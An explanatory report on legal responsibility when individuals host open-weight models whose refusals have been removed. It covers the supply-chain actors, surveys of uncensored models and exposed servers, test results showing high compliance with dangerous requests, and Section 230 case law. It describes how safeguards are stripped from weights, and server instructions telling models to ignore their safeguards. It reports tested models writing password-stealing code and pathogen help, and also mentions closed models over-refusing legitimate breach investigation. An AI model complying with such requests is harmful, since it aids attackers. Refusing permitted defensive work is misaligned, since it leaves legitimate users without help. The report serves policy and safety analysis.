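# Who is responsible when individuals host open-weight AI models with the safeguards removed

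## What does it mean to host a model with its safeguards removed, and who is involved?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. Some people alter models to stop them from refusing requests that their developers trained them to refuse, and the result is usually called an uncensored model. Some people also make uncensored models available to strangers online, sometimes for money and sometimes by accident.

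When a user of such a service writes malware with it or makes a sexual image of a real person, quite a few people have contributed to the harm, and most of them have never been in contact. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was "unclear who should be held accountable" when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Nine months later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still treated the question as open. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

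### Weights, and what it takes to run them

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) likens weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. A language model has billions of them, and they fit in an ordinary file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025 has about 21 billion parameters in a 12.8-gibibyte file and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many laptops have that much memory.

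To answer a request, a computer has to load the model's weights into memory and carry out the arithmetic that produces a reply, which engineers call inference. Running a model for other people also requires a network connection and a program that accepts requests over it, which is available as free software. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the most widely used of these programs, Ollama, which takes a single command to install and runs on anything from a laptop to a rented cloud machine.

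*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that an individual cannot run a model as large as 2.8 trillion parameters on hardware at home. Hadley, who directs the group Tech Against Terrorism, regards this as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody with the means decides to run the model for everyone else. A host therefore gives people access to a model they may have neither the equipment nor the skill to run themselves.

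Publishing the weights also ends the developer's control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that users could reach only through a service the company controlled. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's open-weight release later that year, which it could not have reversed. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections to existing copies nor revoke anyone's access.

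### Safeguards inside the weights and around the service

A commercial chatbot has safeguards both in its weights and in the service around it. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the service adds filters that check requests and answers, logs, user accounts, and staff who can ban a customer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filtering and bans depend on controlling access to the model. Only the trained refusals remain when someone downloads the model, and people with modest skills can now remove them cheaply.

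People who download a model don't receive the safeguards around a hosted service, so they don't need to remove them. Whoever runs the model has to rebuild those safeguards. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can easily turn it off.

"Safeguards removed" describes two separate decisions, often made by different people. One is to alter the model's weights, and the other is to run the altered model without filters or accounts. A host can run an uncensored model and still block requests for sexual images of children, keep logs and ban users. A court or regulator asking what the host could reasonably have done can consider these measures, regardless of who altered the weights.

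The word "uncensored" describes how a model responds to requests, not what it is used for. Hadley tested terrorism-related requests on models including two whose safety training had been removed, and those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. But NPR reports legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of possible attacks. That ambiguity will cause problems wherever liability depends on intent.

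### Who stands between the developer and the user

The weights usually pass through several hands on the way to a user. One person can fill more than one of these roles.

| Actor | Part in the chain | What they can know | What they can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the original model and publishes the weights | How the model behaved before release; almost nothing about later use | The training, the licence and the decision to publish |
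| Modifier | Alters the weights to remove refusals | What the alteration does, and why they made it | Whether to publish the result, and how to describe it |
| Redistributor | Repackages the altered model, often so that it runs on smaller computers | The name and description of the model, sometimes little else | Their own copies |
| Repository | Stores weights and lets people download them | Labels, uploader accounts, complaints | Removal from the site, conditions on downloading |
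| Host | Runs the model and answers other people's requests | Every request and reply, if they choose to look | Filters, accounts, logs, the off switch |
| Infrastructure company | Supplies computing, network access, a domain name or payment processing | Who the customer is; rarely what the model produces | Whether to keep the customer |
| User | Sends requests | Their own purpose | What they ask for and what they do with the answer |

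The evidence suggests that modifiers and redistributors are mostly separate groups. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the repository Hugging Face, found that only 24 per cent of modifiers also redistributed. Redistributors took models from public pages, and the researchers saw no coordination. Redistributors also differed in what they could be expected to know. One of the three largest found models by searching for words that signal missing refusals. For another, uncensored models made up about 6 per cent of a catalogue of more than 26,000, most of it ordinary conversion work. A rule that bases responsibility on knowledge would treat these two very differently, although they do much the same thing with the files.

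A company that runs a model repository can see more of what is circulating than a developer can, though often only from labels. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October 2026 the company took down a model whose title advertised it for offensive cyber work, while others with similar marketing stayed up. The company did not explain the difference. The policy is hard to apply partly because missing refusals do not prove that anyone designed a model for attacks. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a partner firm scans uploads for malicious code. This protects the person downloading the file but does not show what the model will write when asked.

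Infrastructure companies know the least about content but can put considerable pressure on hosts. In 2025 payment processors pushed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised, downloaded the models before the deadline and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai changed its policy because it needed card payments, so the same pressure would not affect a site that takes no payments. Some hosts also depend on fewer suppliers. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) observes that someone who runs a model on their own premises can be their own infrastructure provider, though they still need an internet connection to serve anyone else.

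Casper and colleagues expect long chains like this, often spread over several countries, to make it harder to determine who is accountable. That seems right, but the host is the only actor between developer and user who can watch a harmful exchange as it happens and stop it. Much of the legal argument is about whether being in that position creates a duty.

### Storing a model and running one

The table uses "host" in a narrow sense, to mean running a model. Journalists and engineers also say that Hugging Face "hosts" models, meaning that it stores the files for download. The same company may do both, and its legal position can then differ between the two activities.

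A model repository distributes other people's files unchanged. The law already deals with similar services, such as sites that store users' videos. A running model, however, produces new text or a new image for each request. The user wrote the request, the developer did most of the training, the modifier changed how the model responds, and the host's machine did the computing, so nobody wrote the output in the ordinary sense. Rules that protect a service because its content came from other people were not written with this situation in mind, and how far they apply to it is an open question.

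Deleting a model from a repository also has a different effect from shutting down a hosted one. Deletion makes the model harder for casual users to find, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that motivated people can still get copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. When a host shuts a model down, everyone who relied on that service loses access immediately, though the host can restart it later from the same file.

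### Four example operators

Four invented operators, each modelled on arrangements researchers have documented, cover most situations in which a small actor might face a legal claim or prosecution.

The *open home server* belongs to a hobbyist who runs an uncensored model for private use, on a machine with no login that responds to anyone on the internet who finds it. "Home" refers more to the amateur owner than to the building. This is an easy mistake to make, because the software Xu and colleagues studied comes without a login. A standard installation responds only to the computer it runs on, but a popular packaged version and many tutorials open it to the wider network. Strangers can then question, load, copy and delete models, so an outsider could put an uncensored model on the machine of someone who never chose one. The researchers counted open servers regardless of which model they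 ran, and many were rented cloud machines.

The owner of a *free public site* is an unpaid individual who deliberately offers uncensored text and image generation to anyone, using downloaded models that other people have altered. The site has no customers or revenue, and the owner decides whether to keep any records. Services like this can reach people with no technical knowledge. For example, 10a Labs found projects that offer uncensored models through chat bots on the messaging app Telegram.

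The *paid service* is a sole trader or small firm that altered a model itself and sells access to it, so it is both modifier and host. Unlike the hobbyist, it has paying customers, advertising and a bank account. 10a Labs describe a similar but larger company that commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer and charges for its use.

The *uploader* alters a model and publishes the weights on a repository, but does not run the model for anyone else. They never see users' requests or the model's replies, and they cannot take back copies that others have downloaded, so any responsibility they bear must rest on altering and publishing the model.

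### The legal terms

An *intermediary* is a service that carries or stores information supplied by others, and the law limits its liability for that reason. In the EU and the UK, a service that stores users' content keeps this protection only if it acts once it knows the content is illegal. In the US, a statute known as Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it has no general requirement that the service act on content it knows is illegal.

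Without such protection, a person who sues still needs a legal ground for the claim, most commonly *negligence*, or roughly, harmful carelessness. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. In the case of the open home server, the argument would be about whether a reasonable hobbyist would have set a password and could have foreseen what a stranger might do. The stranger's crime would make the claim harder to win, because courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for harm that another caused by a deliberate crime.

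Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every precaution, although the claimant must still prove the defect and its link to the injury. Whether this applies to the paid service depends largely on whether a model, or access to one over the internet, counts as a product.

*Secondary liability* means being legally responsible for someone else's wrong, typically because one helped or encouraged it. Courts tend to consider what the helper knew and how closely the help was tied to the particular wrong. These factors are hard to apply to the uploader, who helped every later user a little but doesn't know any of them.

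A *regulatory duty* tells a business or service what it must do in advance, such as assessing risks or checking users' ages. A regulator can enforce it with orders and fines before anyone is harmed. A *criminal offence* requires a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious crimes, evidence of what the accused knew or intended. Some statutes make it a crime to ignore a regulator's demand for information, so an operator who never opens the regulator's letter may be prosecuted for failing to respond, regardless of what the model did.

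## How common is this, and what harm has been documented?

Researchers have found many uncensored models and many computers that let strangers send requests to AI models. They have not counted how many of those computers run uncensored models, so nobody knows how many people host them. In tests, uncensored models comply with most dangerous requests. Reports of criminals and extremists using them are scattered, and none of the main studies traces an injury to a particular uncensored model.

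### Models in circulation

10a Labs made the most detailed count. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in model names and descriptions, and went through everything that 15 prolific modifiers had published. They found 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into categories. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as redistributors' compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Three accounts had published 52 per cent of the copies.

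These totals are approximate. The researchers did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. They counted pages on Hugging Face, and several pages can hold the same weights. They did not cover private copies or most other download sites.

The growth is more certain. People published roughly 89 original modified models a month before a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

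*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 pages on Hugging Face by September 2025 that matched its search terms for uncensored models. The terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that still refuse requests. Even so, it was less than half of one per cent of the more than two million models on the site at the time. Together the pages had about 43 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38 million for a single popular ordinary model. Downloads aren't a count of users, because someone who rents a new cloud machine may download the same file again.

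*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models, but it included any model without effective safeguards, even original releases that came without them. Its most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is one of these original releases.

A model can outlast the account that published it, because redistributors keep copies under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs reports that those models survive as further copies elsewhere, but does not say how many. The finding is believable because the mechanism is simple, and it means a repository cannot expect to remove a model by removing an account. 10a Labs did not measure how much harder a removal makes the model to find.

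### Servers that strangers can reach

The best evidence on arrangements like the open home server is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that were running Ollama and open to the public internet.

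The researchers saw 36 per cent of these only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings. The number open on any given day was therefore probably far below 175,000.

SentinelLABS found that at least 201 of these servers, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could read only the instructions that a server disclosed, so they may have missed others. Servers running models whose safeguards had been removed by altering the weights could also easily be missing from the count, because those models don't need such instructions. The true number of servers running models without safeguards may be many times higher, but the scan gives no basis for an estimate.

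It is also unclear how many of the servers were in people's homes. By one classification, 56 per cent were on the kind of networks that household internet providers run; by another, 32 per cent were. Between 16 and 19 per cent could not be classified. SentinelLABS connects this gap to the difficulty of finding out who is responsible for a server, which matters for enforcement. But the unclassified share is a poor measure of anonymity, because a server on an unclassified network may have an owner who is easy to find, and knowing that a server is on a home connection does not reveal its owner's name.

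Nearly half the servers advertised that their models could use tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to write spam and phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. The scan doesn't show whether this has happened, because it recorded what the servers offered, not what anyone asked them to do.

### Paid access

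How rare commercial hosting looks depends on where one searches. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, and found one uncensored model among 529. Lin and colleagues searched directories of consumer AI applications and found that 52 of the 188 web applications they examined ran on models that were uncensored under the study's broad definition. One of the 52 reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

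Venice.ai is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found. It sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including both well-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and openly uncensored ones. It also supplies hobbyists. Redistributors made 73 repackaged versions of the uncensored model that Venice.ai commissioned, and 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub either used that model or connected to the company's paid service. At least one of those projects was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

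Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, is closer to the paid service than to the other three example operators, because it alters its models itself. Its name is the usual term for one method of removing refusals. According to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026), the company released an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in August 2026, followed in October by a cheaper product that it advertised to "product owners and defenders".

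The company argues that people who defend computer systems have to do many of the same things as people who attack them. Its page *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* gives several examples: reproducing a known flaw to check that a patch works, writing rules to detect a newly announced attack, and testing a client's systems with permission. A model trained to refuse anything that looks like hacking will get in the way of this work. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports a co-founder's view that defenders need to be able to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible".

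This argument has some support. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that leading American models declined to help Hugging Face investigate a breach in 2026, so it used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead. But GLM-5.2 is a standard open-weight release, so the episode is better evidence that some models refuse too much than that defenders need one that refuses nothing. SC Media found security firms divided, with some valuing uncensored models for advanced testing and others preferring to adapt existing models themselves. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* doubts that defenders gain as much as attackers, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

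The defensive argument is also much stronger when a company has vetted its customers. As of September 2026, Abliteration had no robust identity checks. Wright reports that the service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen when the news site TechCrunch tested it.

The company sets some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*) that its models will not describe child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises filters that business customers can configure to refuse, rewrite or redact requests. It also advertises "zero retention by default". A host can therefore sell safeguards while keeping no record of what customers asked for.

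### Measured compliance

The strongest evidence is on how uncensored models respond to dangerous requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7 per cent of the time. 10a Labs quotes a lower figure for modified models, 74.1 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper.

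A model can comply with a test request without producing anything dangerous. Some of Sokhansanj's requests tested rules particular to China, including those on social stability, and an answer that breaks these rules may be lawful elsewhere. A model can also comply but give a wrong answer.

*AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes a similar comparison that Anthropic's researchers ran on a more capable model. They removed the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3, and its scores on three public tests of refusal fell from about 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, with no significant loss of ability. Anthropic concluded that states and others would probably use models like this to cause real harm. That is a forecast from a company whose closed models compete with open-weight ones, but the test results don't depend on it.

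The two uncensored models that complied with almost every terrorism-related request were part of a larger pilot of 27 models and almost 2,500 requests, reported in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that a web search would not easily turn up. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom along with the two uncensored ones. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Safeguards evidently fail often even when nobody has removed them, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of removing them.

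The pilot also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the group had listed, and it used single questions in English with no follow-up. Tech Against Terrorism therefore regards the results as a minimum. The two uncensored models tested are too few to represent the thousands in circulation.

### Reported use

Much of the evidence about how people use uncensored models comes from published software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to one. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. An AI classifier labelled 411, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

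The researchers had not measured this classifier's accuracy either, and its malicious category was broad. Besides hacking, fraud and malware, it included any content that specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. Published code shows that somebody built a tool, but not that it worked or that anybody used it against a victim.

Lin and colleagues looked more directly at offenders by reading three underground forums, where they found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Most concerned erotic role-play, malicious code or hacking. Experienced members were also teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots. Some of the role-play they found in their wider study involved child sexual abuse.

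Individual reports can rest on very little evidence. In January 2026 the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists online, described a post in a pro-ISIS chatroom. The user claimed to have asked an uncensored AI service how much explosive it would take to destroy a building in the United States, and said that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. The group's researchers tried to get such instructions from the free version and failed, according to its *Extremist Content Online*. They did not test the paid version, so the claim remains unconfirmed. NPR later cited the same post among a handful of anecdotes, along with people on X who said they had made pornography with uncensored models.

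### Proven injury

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases, all real attacks or plots, in which AI assisted with terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not separate uncensored models from ordinary chatbots, and NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence and to make sexual abuse images of children. A link to a death also does not establish that the attack would have failed without the AI.

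The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that little harm has occurred. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with the model's developer, and a host who keeps no logs cannot reconstruct how the model was used. Investigators may recover a conversation from a suspect's device, but a victim of fraud has no obvious way to learn which model wrote the message.

Most of this research also concerns text. Sokhansanj left out image generators but noted that people routinely use them for fraudulent deepfakes and pornography. A sexual image of a real person can harm that person without any further crime, so studies of text models probably understate the harm a free public site with an image generator could do.

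Even a well-documented case would not establish how much harm the uncensored model had added. The user might have found the same information through a search engine, got it from an ordinary chatbot by rewording the request, or run the same model at home. Tech Against Terrorism compared answers with web searches, but its headline result covers all 27 models together. The relevant comparison for a host is narrower, because it depends on what the particular user would have done without that service. A skilled criminal with a good computer would have lost very little without it, but someone with only a phone might have had no other way to use an uncensored model. Nobody has measured how many of a typical host's users are in the second position.

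## Does Section 230 protect a US host from claims over what its model says?

Section 230 probably does not protect a host if the model supplied the part of the answer that caused the harm. The law covers information that someone else provided, and a sentence that a model has just composed is hard to describe that way. But courts had not decided the point as of August 2026, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Small hosts who run other people's models also have arguments for protection that Google and OpenAI lack.

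### What the statute protects

Before Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, courts had held that removing some offensive posts made an online service liable for those it failed to remove. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explains in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that this gave services a reason not to moderate at all, and that Congress wanted to remove that reason.

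The main provision of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A host therefore has to show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information.

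Running such a service is the easiest requirement to meet. The definition covers any service or system that gives multiple users access to a computer server, with no minimum size and no requirement to make money. A home server open to other users fits that definition about as well as Facebook does.

The definition also includes an "access software provider", which means someone who supplies software or tools for tasks such as filtering, choosing, analysing, digesting, searching, reorganising or translating content. This helps a host, because it shows that Congress expected some protected services to process content as well as store it. However, a provider that meets the definition still can't use the defence for any information it helps to create.

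A claim treats the host as a publisher, and Section 230 bars it, if the host could meet the legal duty behind the claim only by monitoring other people's content. Courts sometimes allow claims about a company's own product. In August 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island allowed negligence and product claims against the company behind an anonymous police tip line, after a man said that false tips had brought officers to confront him. Goldman calls this clearly wrong in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, because the statute protects services that pass content on without reviewing it. The disagreement matters for the owner of the open home server, who is more likely to face a claim about the missing password than about a particular sentence the model wrote.

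The main obstacle to applying Section 230's protection to AI is the definition of an information content provider, which includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. More than one person can therefore be a provider of the same text, and a host that is partly responsible for creating it does not keep the protection just because the user is also responsible.

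Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, including those for child sexual abuse material, or against federal copyright claims. It does block state laws that conflict with it, and the only state crimes it exempts from this are certain sex-trafficking and prostitution offences. A host could therefore try to use Section 230 as a defence to other state charges.

Section 230's effect on state intellectual property claims is less clear. Goldman notes that courts in the Ninth Circuit apply Section 230 to these claims, while courts elsewhere are less willing to. This could affect someone whose face appears in a generated image, because many states let people sue over the commercial use of their likeness and some courts treat that right as intellectual property.

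### The material-contribution test

A literal reading of "in part" would remove nearly all the protection, because any website contributes something to what its users post. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the phrase more narrowly in 2008, in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*.

Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. To sign up, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and their preferences for a roommate on the same points. Housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination. The court denied the site immunity for the required questions and for the searches that relied on the answers. It granted immunity for an open-ended comment box, even though some users had written discriminatory comments there.

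The difference was that the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality of the answers by requiring the information that the housing groups said was unlawful. With the open box, it had only provided a place to write.

Roommates.com lost its immunity but still won the case four years later, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

### Rulings involving generative AI

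The closest rulings concern advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta*, decided by a federal trial court in California in 2024, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Meta's software had adjusted how the advertisements looked so that more people would respond. The court accepted that this could contribute enough to the advertisements to defeat immunity.

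*Bouck v. Meta*, from the same court in March 2026, involved investors who had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that the scammers had typed in a message and Meta's generative AI tool had turned it into finished advertisements, adding images and language of its own. In response to the argument that the scammers had started the process, the judge said "that language is still the creation of Meta", as quoted in Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

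On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a very similar scam. The claimants in that case had complained that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, not that its AI wrote them. The judge held that Section 230 protects tools that distribute content neutrally, and that only the scammers had chosen to lie.

The investors in *Bouck* eventually lost. They had defeated immunity by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but in June 2026 the judge ruled that this argument made theirs a securities fraud case, which a federal statute prevented them from bringing under state law. The judge's March reasoning on immunity is still the most useful guide available, though it is one trial judge's view and had to assume that the investors' allegations were true.

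*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) came out the other way because X had used AI to moderate content. The court held that this did not remove X's Section 230 protection. Deciding what to do with a user's post is a traditional publisher's decision, whether a person or a program makes it. The case therefore offers little help to a host whose model writes the content.

Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot had allegedly made. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left AI-specific questions for later, so the ruling offers little guidance on Section 230 immunity.

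Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may come closer to answering the question. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) identifies Section 230 as a possible issue. The disputes reported so far concern where the cases should be heard. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a New York judge declined in July to pause another case's transfer to Texas.

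### Whose information is the answer?

A host claiming immunity would first argue that users write the prompts. That argument should sometimes succeed. If a user types a false accusation and asks the model to translate it into French, the accusation is the user's, and the statute lists translation among the functions it protects. But if a user asks for a short biography and the model invents a criminal conviction, the user contributed nothing to the falsehood.

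Much misuse of uncensored models falls between these cases. For example, a user might ask for a phishing email and the model might supply convincing wording. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, that wording would be the host's. The host could answer that a phishing email is illegal because of the deception, which the user chose, and that *Roommates.com* requires a contribution to the illegality, not just to the wording. That argument is reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that the scammers in *Bouck* had also chosen to deceive.

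The host can also argue that it neither wrote nor trained the model, which Meta could not argue about its advertising tool. A hobbyist running a downloaded model supplies only a computer and electricity, while the developer, the modifier and the user do everything that shapes the answer.

Section 230 protects a host only if another provider supplied the disputed information. The model's developer provided the weights, but not the defamatory sentence the model produced. The host can't name the model as the provider either, because the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity". That leaves the user, and if the user contributed nothing harmful, the host has no other provider to name.

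The host's best reply is that the definition of a content provider covers people "responsible" for creating information, and owning the machine that ran the model may not make someone responsible. A court that accepted this argument could find that a passive host was not a content provider, but it would still have to explain who was.

A host could also argue in its defence that it is more neutral than a company whose chatbot refuses some requests, because an uncensored model treats every request alike. But the neutrality defence in *Suddeth* covered the distribution of advertisements that other people had written. Courts disagree even about whether neutrality protects the distribution of other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok immunity after its algorithm recommended a dangerous challenge video to a child.

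At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the list of protected functions covers writing. He said that AI produces poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", GZERO Media reports. His remark has no legal force, but it fits the text, because nothing on the list resembles composing something new.

The case against immunity is that the chatbot's statements are new. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that the defence should fail whenever a claimant can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. Some defenders of immunity reply that a model only rearranges what others have written. Baughman answers, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and the law still holds them responsible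 for libel. Baughman's firm represents Starbuck against Google, so Baughman has a stake in this argument. But Brown, in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover chatbot output.

The fact that a model's answer is new shows that somebody created it, but not that the host did. This distinction doesn't help Google, which both trained and ran Bard, but it is the only real argument for immunity open to a host who downloaded a model that someone else trained. The claimant still has the better argument, because responsibility "in part" for creating the content is a low bar and the host chose to run the program that wrote the answer. Immunity is most likely to survive where the user supplied the harmful content and the model only reworked it.

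### Does choosing an uncensored model count?

If a court decides that the host created the model's answer, the host has no Section 230 immunity, whichever model it chose. The choice of model matters only if the court is inclined to treat the answer as the user's. The claimant would then argue that choosing a model without refusals was a material contribution to the illegality.

The nearest precedent is an August 2025 decision by the federal appeals court in New York, which refused Section 230 immunity to EZ Lynk. The company ran a kind of app store for programs that alter how a vehicle performs, including some that defeat its emission controls. According to the government's complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with one maker of these programs about two years before its launch and later ran a Facebook support group with it. The court inferred that the company had recruited such makers and so was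 not a neutral intermediary. Goldman objects that this reasoning could reach every app store, since they all work with developers on compatibility.

Choosing an uncensored model is probably not enough on its own for a host to lose Section 230 protection. Downloading one from a public page falls well short of what EZ Lynk allegedly did, since the host has not recruited anyone and the modifier may not know the host exists. Software for defeating emission controls has an obvious unlawful purpose, but security researchers and others have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

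The host's own words could change that. A site that offered to undress anyone in a photograph would be encouraging what makes the image unlawful, much as Roommates.com required users to give the answers for which it lost immunity. Standing instructions could have a similar effect, because a host who tells a model to ignore its safeguards has shaped its answers without changing the weights.

A host who altered nothing is therefore in a better position than one who removed the refusals, but only under the material-contribution test. If running the model is enough to make someone a creator of its output, Section 230 protects neither. Even under the material-contribution test, the host who removed the refusals can argue that doing so made harmful answers possible but did not determine their content.

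Adding filters should not weaken a host's position. Section 230 separately protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, and *Ryan* indicates that a service does not lose immunity by using AI to block it. Baughman doubts that this protection extends to what a company's own AI writes. That may be right, but it is not a reason for a host to leave the filters off.

### Why early dismissal matters

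At the start of a case, a defendant can ask the court to dismiss it by arguing that the claim fails even if every allegation is true. If the judge refuses, the parties usually move on to discovery, where they exchange documents and question witnesses, and then perhaps to trial. The owner of a free public site, unlike Meta, probably can't pay for this process and may settle a claim they would have won.

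In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) considers early dismissal the main benefit of Section 230. The article responds to *California v. Meta*, a ruling of 10 August 2026 that arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram are addictive and protect children poorly. The trial judge had dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue, and Meta appealed before the case finished.

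The Ninth Circuit held that it had no power to hear the appeal. American courts normally allow a single appeal, after final judgment. They make a narrow exception for rulings that settle an issue conclusively, are separate from the merits and cannot be effectively reviewed later. Meta's case met none of these conditions. The court reasoned that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so an appeal after judgment is enough to protect that defence. The federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

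Judges can still dismiss weak cases at the outset. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed one under Section 230 but let the claimants rewrite their complaint. However, the Ninth Circuit has now ruled for the first time that a host in the western states has no automatic right to an immediate appeal if the trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case.

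*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that services without Meta's money will have to fight lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and may remove lawful speech to avoid them. But the ruling also helps claimants, who may not have much money either. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that a company could make a case longer and more expensive if it could appeal every decision separately.

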